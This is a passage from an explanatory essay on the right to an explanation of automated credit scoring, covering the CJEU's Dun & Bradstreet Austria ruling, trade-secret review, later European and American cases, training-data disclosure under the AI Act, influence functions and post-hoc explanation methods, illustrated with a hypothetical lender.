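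The Court suggested that a company might satisfy this duty with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation does not satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also cannot refuse to explain because its method is complicated.

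It did not go through the Vienna court's seven items one by one, so their fate has to be inferred from its reasoning:

| Item in the Vienna court's question | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| Information on how the agency processed her data, pseudonymised if necessary, so that she can check compliance with the GDPR | Partly survives: she can demand an explanation of the processing, but contested data about other people go to the authority or court first |
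| The input data | Survives: she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and can see them under the general right of access |
| The parameters and input variables | Survives for her own data; undecided for other ingredients, such as regional statistics |
| The influence of each on the score | Survives in some form, but the Court did not require exact weights |
| Where the parameters and variables came from | Undecided |
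| Why she received her score and what it implies | Survives: the right covers the result, and Article 15 separately covers its consequences |
| A list of the score categories and the meaning of each | Undecided |

The expert's demand for the formula has the least support, because the Court quoted official guidelines under which a company need not disclose its full algorithm. The Court left the details to the court in Vienna, so whether the company must disclose the values and intervals remains open. A good counterfactual would convey some of the same information.

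The Court's reason for rejecting the formula is questionable. A formula may be a poor explanation for CK but still be what an expert acting for her would need. She could have received a plain account to read and a technical one for the expert to check. The objection is also weaker for simple systems, and the Court referred only to a "complex" formula. If the hypothetical lender used a points table for its three inputs, the table might well be the most intelligible explanation available.

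The most important question left open is whether CK must be able to check that the account is true. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's adviser in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, thought the information must let her verify that it is accurate and that the method and criteria led to the result. He would also have required the company to describe how it weighted its criteria. The Court adopted much of his reasoning but did not repeat either requirement.

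The court required an explanation of the method "actually applied", so a false account breaches Article 15. It also held that the agency must explain the difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the favourable result it had reported to CK. But CK knew to ask about the difference only because it was so obvious. If the agency had sent her a plausible account of a mediocre score, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

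### Showing the secret to a judge

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is the subject of reasonable efforts to keep it so. According to the Vienna court, Austria's highest civil court had already accepted that profiling algorithms qualify. An Austrian statute went further and excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that Article 15 precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a balance that has to be struck case by case. It set out the following procedure instead:

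1. The company identifies information that it would otherwise have to give the person, but that it believes contains a trade secret or other people's personal data.
2. It hands that information to the data protection authority or the court. It cannot just assert that the material is secret.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in access against the interests in secrecy, in the light of the particular case.
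4. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the contested material or part of it. Secrecy cannot justify refusing her all information.

Richard de la Tour expected companies to rarely need this procedure. If they do not have to disclose the algorithm, an ordinary explanation will not usually reveal a secret. That seems right in many cases. If the hypothetical lender tells an applicant that her estimated chance of default would have been 8% instead of 11% without her debts, its competitors learn almost nothing.

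When the procedure is necessary, however, it may deprive the affected person of the details she needs to test the explanation and contest the decision, as the Vienna court warned. Somebody at the authority would then have to find the weaknesses in the company's method without hearing from an opponent who has studied it, which would take statistical training and a lot of time.

Closed review also has the advantage that an authority can look at a hundred other people's scores, as the expert wanted, which CK cannot do without intruding on their privacy. This could be a better way to find out whether the agency really used the formula it described than giving the formula to CK. But someone has to carry out the check. The Vienna court had asked whether the reviewing body must verify independently that the company's information is accurate, but in its answer the CJEU mentioned only the weighing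 of interests. A reviewer could comply fully with that answer, decide that the formula should stay secret, and never run the formula on CK's data.

The EU's trade secrets directive already provides a less drastic arrangement. In lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, a court can restrict confidential documents to a small group of people, who may not use or disclose what they learn. The group must include at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers. The CJEU quoted this provision but neither extended it to access requests nor ruled out something similar. Partial disclosure on these terms would have allowed CK's lawyer to question the method without making it public. Even if a court keeps the formula from her side altogether, it could tell her whether an expert had reproduced her score from it, which would answer the question the CJEU left open without revealing anything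 a competitor could use.

### What courts and authorities have done since

Within two weeks, the Austrian authority sent a circular to the credit industry's trade association, describing the new standard as high (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to concern the individual's own case. Companies that broke their duties could face fines.

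German judges soon set a more concrete standard. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman whom one bank after another had refused consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. She sued the credit agency that had supplied her scores. The regional court found that the agency's general statements did not show which information had moved her score, in which direction or how strongly. It ordered the agency to state, for each item of data used, what her score would have been without that item. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to remove them together and report the combined effect. For example, if one unpaid bill is enough to lower a score and a person has two, removing either alone would change nothing, and she might wrongly conclude that unpaid bills did not matter.

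The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages, and according to the judgment's headnote, trade secrecy did not defeat her claim. This was a change from 2014, when Germany's highest civil court accepted that a credit agency's weightings were secret. The order gives the applicant most of what she would want from the weights without requiring disclosure of the formula. But it gives her no way to confirm the figures and does not explain why an item counts at all.

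Other decisions have also favoured disclosure. One, published by noyb (2025), found that an automated "RiskIndicator" infringed Article 22 and that the company had not told the complainant about the indicator's logic. In October 2025, according to its annual report, the Datenschutzbehörde ordered a credit agency to explain which personal data and mathematical and statistical principles produced a score, how important each input was, and how the score might affect future contracts. That order was not yet final when the authority reported it. A court in Wiesbaden required SCHUFA to explain the factors behind one person's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026).

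Two Austrian judgments of 11 June 2026 set limits. In the first, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score, which could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court thought this possibility was enough to require an explanation. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about the man based on the score.

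This limit matters in practice because the company that bought the score usually holds the evidence. A customer who sees no option to pay by invoice may not realise that anyone has made a decision about them. The Bayreuth court required the woman to show that particular companies had turned her down, but then presumed that companies that pay for a score rely on it, and left the agency to prove otherwise. Another Bavarian court instead put the burden of proof on the affected person.

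The second Austrian judgment concerned statistics that a credit agency uses to calculate scores and that may be the same for many people. PPC Land reports that the court held these are not personal data, even when the agency uses them to calculate a particular person's score, so the general right of access does not cover them. The court expressly left open whether a company must disclose them as part of the logic involved. More than a year after the CJEU's ruling, it is therefore still undecided whether companies must disclose the "parameters" in the Vienna court's list.

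### Two American cases

American courts have dealt with secret scores mainly under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits what public bodies can do to people without a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal records. COMPAS rated Eric Loomis a high risk, and the judge referred to this when sentencing him to six years in prison, after he pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The developer, Northpointe, treated how it weighted the information as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

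The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It required future reports to warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool treats minority offenders. It also said judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

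Checking the inputs is worthwhile, but it would not have revealed a mistake in the calculation or an indefensible weight. Loomis could have confirmed that the tool had recorded his arrests correctly without learning whether they counted for almost nothing or nearly everything. The warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still cannot tell whether it is unreliable for the man in the dock. The CJEU's standard would require more, at least for decisions covered by Article 22. (The GDPR does not itself apply to criminal sentencing.)

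In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge was more sympathetic. The school district could dismiss teachers who scored badly on EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS kept the software and its calculations secret even from the district, which conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores. Correcting a score was also difficult, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could alter everyone else's results.

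The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, but he did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that leaves people no fair way to challenge the result, the remedy is to stop the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

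The two outcomes conflict less than they appear to. The Wisconsin court believed that the score had not affected Loomis's sentence, whereas a teacher could lose her job over a bad EVAAS score. The Houston ruling was also preliminary and did not find that the district had violated anyone's rights. Still, the Houston judge took verification much more seriously, and his remedy avoids the difficulties of closed review. That remedy particularly suits public bodies, because they choose their suppliers and can make disclosure a condition of the contract. A private lender could do the same when it buys a model, although a court would have less reason to forbid it from using a secret model if customers can go elsewhere.

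### Gaming, security and privacy

Trade secrecy protects the company's investment. Companies also argue that disclosure would make the system less effective, because people who know the criteria will adjust their behaviour to satisfy them. How much this matters depends on the criterion. If applicants learn that debt counts against them and pay some of it off, they become safer borrowers and the lender loses nothing. They cannot change their age, and if they exaggerate their income, the lender can ask for payslips.

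The objection is strong where people can easily change or fake something that is only correlated with the outcome. For example, if a lender counts time at an address, an applicant can put off a move or give a former address. Americans with poor credit have paid strangers with long, clean records to add them to their credit card accounts, which raised their scores without any change in their own habits. Fraud detection is the clearest case. If a bank announces that it reviews transfers above €500 from a new device, thieves will keep their transfers below that amount.

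Even then, the objection justifies withholding only exact thresholds, weights and warning signs, which is much less than companies may claim. Nobody can cheat a lender by learning where its training data came from, how often its model is wrong, or who decided to count time at an address. Secrecy may also protect a criterion that deserves criticism. If people can improve their scores by delaying a move, perhaps the lender should rely less on time at an address. And some applicants will work out the criteria anyway, by applying repeatedly or paying an adviser, so secrecy disadvantages those who can do neither.

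Security is a good reason to withhold passwords, details of how the software is protected, and anything that would help an outsider tamper with its inputs. Affected people seldom need such information. The harder problem is that people can combine their explanations to work out the secret method. Suppose the hypothetical lender's formula multiplies each of its three inputs by a secret weight, adds a secret constant, and converts the total into a percentage by a standard method. Four applicants with sufficiently different facts could work out all four secret numbers by comparing their exact scores. Rounding the scores or giving ranges would make this harder, and applicants would lose little. Copying a model with hundreds of inputs would take far more comparisons, so the risk there comes mainly from companies that can submit made-up applications in bulk.

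The privacy of people in the data is a strong reason to withhold individual records. The expert in CK's case wanted comparison cases that identified the people in them, and it is hard to see why her dispute justifies disclosing a hundred strangers' credit histories. Richard de la Tour thought anonymised examples could help her understand the decision, and a court could inspect the originals. Privacy is a much weaker reason for refusing summaries. A lender can disclose that 3% of the borrowers in its training data had recently arrived in the country without identifying any of them, provided it doesn't break the figures down into groups of only two or three people.

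## Training data: what can be disclosed and what it shows

A lender can usefully describe its training data without releasing any borrower's record. The usual format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They modelled it on the sheets that electronics makers supply with components, which list characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses they recommend, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues did not want the answers automated, because they hoped that writing them would make people think about their choices.

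### A datasheet for the lender

Suppose the lender trained its model on 50,000 loans, 40,000 of its own and 10,000 from a competitor it had taken over. An auditor who learns this will ask whether the two firms recorded debt the same way. If the competitor left out credit card balances, some of its heavily indebted customers appear in the data as people with little debt who defaulted anyway, and the model will give debt too little weight.

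The dates of the loans matter because prices and interest rates change. If the firms made these loans between 2016 and 2019, an applicant who earns 30,000 today is poorer than a borrower who earned 30,000 then, but the formula treats them alike. The later loans were still being repaid during the pandemic, when many lenders let customers postpone payments, so some borrowers who were struggling to pay may have no recorded default.

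The lender can also disclose which groups of people the training data covers. If 3% of the borrowers in the data, or 1,500, had recently arrived in the country, but newcomers make up 15% of today's applicants, the lender is using the model on a group that the data hardly covers. But the lender can only count groups it recorded. Many lenders do not know their borrowers' ethnicity, and data protection law restricts collecting it. In exceptional cases, the AI Act lets developers process such sensitive data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. This permission appears in Article 4a in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended act.

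The datasheet should also define the outcome. If "default" means being 90 days late at any time in the first two years, someone who fell ill, paid four months late and then repaid everything counts the same as someone who repaid nothing. Collection practices also affect who is recorded as defaulting. If one branch called late payers after a week and another waited two months, the second branch's customers will have more recorded defaults even if their finances were no worse.

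Cleaning training data can remove more records from some groups than from others. Suppose the lender started with 54,000 loans and discarded 4,000 because the address history was incomplete. This is ordinary practice, but people who have just arrived or who move often are the most likely to have incomplete histories. If half of the discarded loans had gone to newcomers, the lender removed 2,000 of its 3,500 loans to newcomers. Nobody could tell this from the final total, so the lender has to state in the datasheet how many cases it removed, why, and from which groups.

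The lender has most reason to leave out known flaws. If its staff did not check incomes before 2018, some of the recorded incomes are exaggerated, and the model probably underestimates how much actual income protects against default. An outsider could not work this out from the rest of the sheet. The lender also has to write all this down before it deletes the borrowers' records, because it cannot reconstruct them afterwards and data protection law does not let it keep them for longer than it needs them.

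### The people the lender refused

The lender knows whether someone repaid only if it made the loan. The training data therefore can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and adding more data of the same kind would not help.

Suppose that 6,000 newcomers applied and the staff accepted 1,500, choosing those who could show savings. Of these, 90 defaulted, or 6%. Suppose also that 20% of the 4,500 refused newcomers would have defaulted, or 900 people. The default rate for all newcomers would have been 16.5%. But the model has no input for savings and was trained only on applicants the staff had accepted, so it will estimate newcomers' risk at around 6%. If the lender lets the model decide, many people will be accepted whose real risk is well above the lender's 10% threshold.

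The model can also overestimate the risk of lending to newcomers. If the staff accepted newcomers mainly on the word of a broker who earned a fee for each loan, the ones they accepted might have been worse risks than the ones they refused. The lender might never find out that the model was wrong, because ordinary monitoring shows which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Employers have the same problem, since they see the work only of the people they hired.

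Credit analysts call attempts to fill this gap *reject inference*. The lender can assign refused applicants the outcomes of accepted borrowers with the same recorded facts. This assumes that the two groups repay at the same rate, which is false in the savings example and which the lender cannot test with its own data. The lender can also buy information on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but this covers only those who got a loan elsewhere, perhaps on different terms. The most reliable method is to accept a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 200 loans of €3,000 and a default rate of 20%, the lender would lose at most €120,000. Rules against irresponsible lending rightly limit this method, because a borrower who cannot repay is also harmed.

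A datasheet for a lending model should give the acceptance rate, broken down by important groups, and say what the lender did about the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. Without this, a reader may assume that "50,000 past loans" represent everyone who applied.

### What the law requires and who sees it

Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for the data behind high-risk systems. Developers must examine the data's origin and original purpose, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures, and any gaps. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender's model learns only from the loans it approves. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where deployers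 will use the system.

Article 10 requires developers to check the data but does not entitle anyone to a report of the results. That report belongs in the technical documentation required by Annex IV, which uses the term "datasheets". It must cover the datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Annex IV does not explicitly mention the period the data cover, though "scope" probably includes it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

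| Provision | Content on training data | Public | Regulator | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Quality standards and checks | No | Through the documentation | No |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(d) | Datasheets on provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13(3) | Relevant information on the datasets, "when appropriate", for the deployer | No | Yes | No |
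| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Yes | Yes | Yes, like anyone else |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Type, provenance and curation of a general-purpose model's data, for developers who build on it | No | On request | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Overview of the training data | Uncertain | If it investigates | Yes |

A regulator might never use its right to see the documentation. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without a *notified body*, an independent inspector that a member state has authorised. Notified bodies, which the act involves mainly for biometric systems, can get full access to the training data if they need it. For a lending model, a national authority would have to ask. None of the high-risk duties apply before December 2027.

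South Korea comes closer to informing the person. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, operators of high-impact systems, such as those that screen loan applicants, must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as is technically feasible. An overview could be a datasheet or a single sentence about "past loan records". The public may not see any of it. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) describes a draft that required operators to post the main points of the explanation method on their websites. But the final decree left out some of the provisions announced earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026), so the posting duty may have been dropped.

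### Base models whose data the deployer has never seen

Some developers start from a *general-purpose model*, one that another company has trained on enormous amounts of text, images or other material and that can be adapted to many tasks. A software company might use one to rank job applications, or to read bank statements for our lender. Neither the software company nor the lender has seen the data used to train the model.

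Article 53(1)(d) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The form is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025):

- For each type of material, developers choose one of three size bands. The top band for text is anything over 10 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes.
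- They name large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public datasets of that type.
- For websites they scraped themselves, they give the crawler's name, the dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- For material licensed from rightsholders, they state only that licences exist and what type of material they cover.
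- They say whether they used customers' interactions with their products, or text and images generated by other AI models.
- They describe how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Developers need not list individual works in the summary or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, partly to protect trade secrets. The summary is useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a company scraped its site, but it would do little for a loan applicant who suspects that the software misreads bank statements from abroad. Developers have to describe demographic features of the data as a whole only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The category for user data excludes customer data used for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a specific purpose. If the software company fine-tuned the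 model on 20,000 bank statements, the applicant would most want to know about those statements. Annex IV would cover them if the finished product counts as high-risk, so a regulator might see a description of them, but the applicant would not.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Compliance was slow. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found four labelled summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They developed 242 criteria for grading whether the documents are transparent (clear, complete, consistent and correct) and useful (easy to find and understand).

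Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that the group thought needed a summary but for which it had found none. The group had graded 64 of the summaries. No model from the six big companies got more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The only A grades for transparency went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha.

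The summaries' omissions are more informative than their grades. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had by then named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Some statements were too vague to test, such as one that a company "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content.

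The grades mostly measure how well a company filled in the form. Bria AI, whose summary describes training only on licensed material, got an A for usefulness in the first study, although the template requires companies to say very little about such material. The researchers also chose their own weights and counted optional fields as mandatory. Still, their results are consistent with a separate project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, which found that training data was among the subjects on which leading companies disclosed least. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

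Copyright gives companies a reason to be vague, since a precise list of sources could help people sue them. The lab found that the summaries mentioned none of the sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. In other cases the developer may not have the information to disclose. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. A company that combines hundreds of such datasets also takes on their missing and incorrect licence information. A lender describing its own loan records has neither excuse, because it collected the records itself and they are few enough to count.

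### Which cases produced a result

A refused applicant might also ask which past borrowers led the model to give her a score of 11%. The lender can answer exactly by using *leave-one-out influence*, which means removing one old loan from the training data, refitting the model, and recording how much her score changes. Because the model has only three inputs, the lender could repeat this for all 50,000 loans in a few hours.

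Training a large neural network even once can cost millions of dollars, so researchers estimate the change from the finished model instead. Koh and Liang introduced the usual method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), taking it from older work in statistics. The change in a person's score when case *i* is removed is approximately

(1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

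where:

- n is the number of training cases;
- Lᵢ is the model's *loss* on case *i*, a measure of how badly it predicted that case, and ∇Lᵢ lists how fast this loss would rise if each of the model's fitted numbers increased slightly;
- H is a table of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss over all cases rises as the fitted numbers move away from their best values, and H⁻¹ is its inverse;
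- s is the person's score, and ∇s lists how fast it would rise if each fitted number increased slightly.

Each training case moves the model's fitted parameters towards values that predict that case better. Multiplying ∇Lᵢ by H⁻¹/n estimates how far the parameters would shift if the model were refitted without case i, and ∇s converts that shift into a change in the score.

A very crude model might give everyone the average default rate. Its one fitted number is 0.1 if 100 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted. Suppose the loss on each loan is half the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. For a loan that defaulted, ∇L is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, while H and ∇s are both 1. The formula gives −0.9/1,000, so removing the loan should lower everyone's score by 0.09 percentage points. Refitting without the loan lowers the score from 10% to 99/999, or about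 9.91%, which matches the formula's result almost exactly.

The approximation assumes that training found the best possible fitted numbers and that removing one case moves them only slightly. This is reasonable for the lender's formula. But developers often stop training a neural network before it reaches the best fit, and two training runs on the same data can produce different numbers. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and had a correlation of 0.86 with those results for a small neural network. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks.

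Size is a further problem with language models. If a model has 8 billion fitted numbers, H has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a compact approximation of H to study models with up to 52 billion fitted numbers. Even with this approximation, computing ∇Lᵢ for every passage in the training data would have taken about as much computation as training the model. They reduced the computation by first selecting passages that shared keywords with the output, or by handling many outputs at once.

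Tests of accuracy have had mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, for instance at picking out the harmful examples in fine-tuning data. Comparing the model's internal representations of different texts worked better. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Their method was better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the answers, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. So text that moves a model towards an answer does not necessarily support that answer. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) came close to matching the results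 of real retraining, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each prediction it examines, which no lender would do for every refusal.

Even a perfect method would usually show that no particular borrower caused the applicant's refusal, because removing any one of the 50,000 loans that shape a score hardly changes it. Naming the most influential borrowers would also expose their finances. Removing whole groups of loans is more useful. The lender could refit its model without the 10,000 loans from its former competitor and count how many refusals turn into approvals. For a simple model, this takes little computation and identifies nobody, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it.

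### What an affected person can do with the information

The case for disclosing training data only to experts is that most people cannot use a technical account of it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU law, argues that the average person has neither the time nor the skills for technical explanations, while a civil society organisation might. The argument applies to most of the datasheet. A borrower can do little with a description of how two firms recorded credit card debt, but an auditor could use it to find an error that affects thousands of people.

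A few of the facts could matter to her directly. Suppose she is a newcomer and the lender tells her that only 60 of the newcomers in its data had debts as high as hers, and that 6 of them defaulted. That is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate for such borrowers could easily be anywhere from 4% to 20%, so her score of 11% is weak evidence that she belongs above a 10% threshold. The lender's formula may also draw on its other borrowers, but this assumes that debt affects newcomers the same way it affects everyone else, and 60 loans are too few to check that.

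This gives her a reason to ask for a person to review her savings or her repayment record abroad, which the model didn't use. It doesn't show that her score is wrong, since thin data can raise a score as easily as lower it. To make that request, she needs the lender to tell her, in three or four sentences, how many people like her were in the data, what counted as default, which years the loans came from, and that it has no repayment results for the people it refused. She also has to trust what the lender tells her, because if it never mentions the 4,000 loans it discarded, only someone with access to its records can find out.

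## The algorithm: what can be said about how it works

A description of the training data shows what the lender's model learned from. A refused applicant may also want to know how the finished model gets from her facts to a score. The hypothetical lender's model fits on one line:

log-odds of default = −1.0 − 0.04 × income + 0.06 × debt − 0.01 × months at address

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. The *odds* of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €10,000 and has lived at her address for 20 months. Her log-odds are −1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −1.8, so her chance of default is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 14.2%. The lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is 10% or more, so it refuses her.

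### Disclosing a model that people can read

The formula and the threshold are most of what the lender would have to disclose, but an outsider who wanted to reproduce its scores would also need to know whether income is before or after tax, whether debt includes a mortgage, and what the lender enters if an applicant doesn't say when she moved in. The lender would also have to disclose any rules it applies outside the formula, such as refusing everyone under 18, and the date it began using this version, since refitting the model to newer loans would change the numbers. Its reasons for using each input are a separate matter because the formula doesn't include them.

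Few applicants would get much from logarithms, and the Court of Justice has held that sending someone a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. But the lender can put this formula in ordinary words without losing anything. A 10% chance of default corresponds to log-odds of about −2.197. Multiplying everything by 100 and rearranging gives a points table:

- An applicant gets 4 points for every €1,000 of yearly income.
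- She gets 1 point for every month at her address.
- She loses 6 points for every €1,000 of debt.
- The lender approves the loan if she has at least 120 points.

If the lender rounds income and debt to whole thousands, the table gives the same decision as the formula for every possible applicant. Our applicant has 120 + 20 − 60 = 80 points, 40 too few. She can also see that €1,000 of debt removes as many points as six months at her address would add.

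The table also shows a mistake. Someone with no income and no debts who has lived in the same place for ten years has 120 points, so the lender would approve the loan. Time at an address has the smallest weight in the formula, but twenty years in one place is worth 240 points, as much as an income of €60,000. Once somebody noticed the problem, the lender could fix it by capping the points for time at an address.

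### The French list

French law spells out what public bodies must disclose about an algorithm. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists four items that a person can request after an individual decision based on algorithmic processing. The public body must provide them in an intelligible form, unless that would breach a secret protected by law. If our lender were a public body, its answer might look like this:

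| Item in the decree | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| How far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision | A clerk decided after seeing the score. Clerks follow the score in 98 cases out of 100. |
| The data processed and their sources | Income of €30,000, from payslips; debt of €10,000, from a credit agency; 20 months at the address, from the application form |
| The parameters and any weights, applied to the person's situation | 4 points per €1,000 of income, giving 120; 1 point per month, giving 20; minus 6 points per €1,000 of debt, giving −60 |
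| The operations carried out | Adding the points and comparing the total, 80, with the 120 required |

This is more specific than the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". It includes the weights, which the Court of Justice did not expressly require in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But it doesn't include the training data or the error rate, so a person could learn exactly how a model treated her without learning how often it is wrong.

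According to Etalab's *Les algorithmes publics*, a French government guide, the list also applies when software only helps an official to decide, for instance by ranking requests for nursery places. If the decision is fully automated, the public body must also understand the processing well enough to explain in detail how it was applied to the person. Etalab concludes that if a machine learning system cannot be explained, public bodies may use it only to help a human decide. A public body can avoid this partial ban by adding a human reviewer.

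The French rules have rarely helped anyone so far. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 test requests to public and private organisations under these and related provisions. Six received substantive answers, but only the state employment agency provided any of the requested information. It sent the source code of a program for prioritising jobseekers' emails. The researchers also examined 163 court rulings from 2022 to 2024 in which people had relied on the French provision, nearly all about social benefits. The argument failed in all but one. Courts usually reasoned that an algorithm had only selected the person for a check, and that an official had then decided to reclaim the money.

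### Models that nobody can read

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that has 200 inputs and adds up the results of 1,000 *decision trees*, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The lender could print out every tree, but nobody could tell from the printout how debt affects the score. The lender would need a *post-hoc explanation*, a simplified account of how the model works, computed afterwards.

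One common method, *permutation importance*, measures how much the model relies on an input:

1. The lender takes 10,000 past loans that it did not use for training and measures how well the model predicts them. Suppose that if it picks one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model gives the defaulter the higher score 80% of the time.
2. It shuffles the debt figures, so that each borrower has somebody else's debt and everything else stays the same.
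3. It scores the borrowers again. If the model now ranks only 72% of the pairs correctly, the importance of debt is 8 percentage points.
4. It repeats the shuffling several times, takes the average, and then does the same for the other inputs.

The result doesn't show whether more debt raises or lowers the score. It can also understate the importance of debt if the model uses both total debt and monthly repayments, because when the lender shuffles one, the model can still get much of the same information from the other. The lender can check for this by shuffling related inputs together. An input such as the type of residence permit will also have a low overall importance if it decides the outcome for a small group but makes no difference to anyone else.

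*Partial dependence* shows the direction of an effect. The lender sets everyone's debt to zero, leaves their other details unchanged, and calculates the average score. It repeats this with debts of €1,000, €2,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve. But an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose the model treats a long stay at one address as a good sign in people over 30 and a bad sign in younger people, who may still live with their parents. The curve for time at an address could then be flat, as if the input had no effect. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant would show both effects. The method also scores people who could not exist, such as someone with no debt who repays €600 a month, and the model's results for them may be meaningless.

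A *surrogate* is a readable model that imitates one too complex to read. A lender can build one by running 10,000 applicants through the complex model and fitting a points table or a small decision tree to its decisions, rather than to the borrowers' repayments. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate agrees with the model it imitates.

High fidelity can be misleading. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of the 10,000 applicants, and all 500 disagreements are among the 1,500 people the model refused. The surrogate then misdescribes a third of the refusals, because its rules would have approved those loans. Even a surrogate that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 85%. The lender should report fidelity separately for refusals and approvals, and for important groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises an earlier audit,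 which found that the fidelity of one type of surrogate differed substantially between protected groups in areas such as finance and healthcare.

A surrogate could agree with the model on every decision and still use different inputs. For example, people with large debts usually have large monthly repayments, so a surrogate based on total debt could imitate a model based on monthly repayments. An applicant who read the surrogate would not learn that she might get the loan by spreading her existing debts over a longer period.

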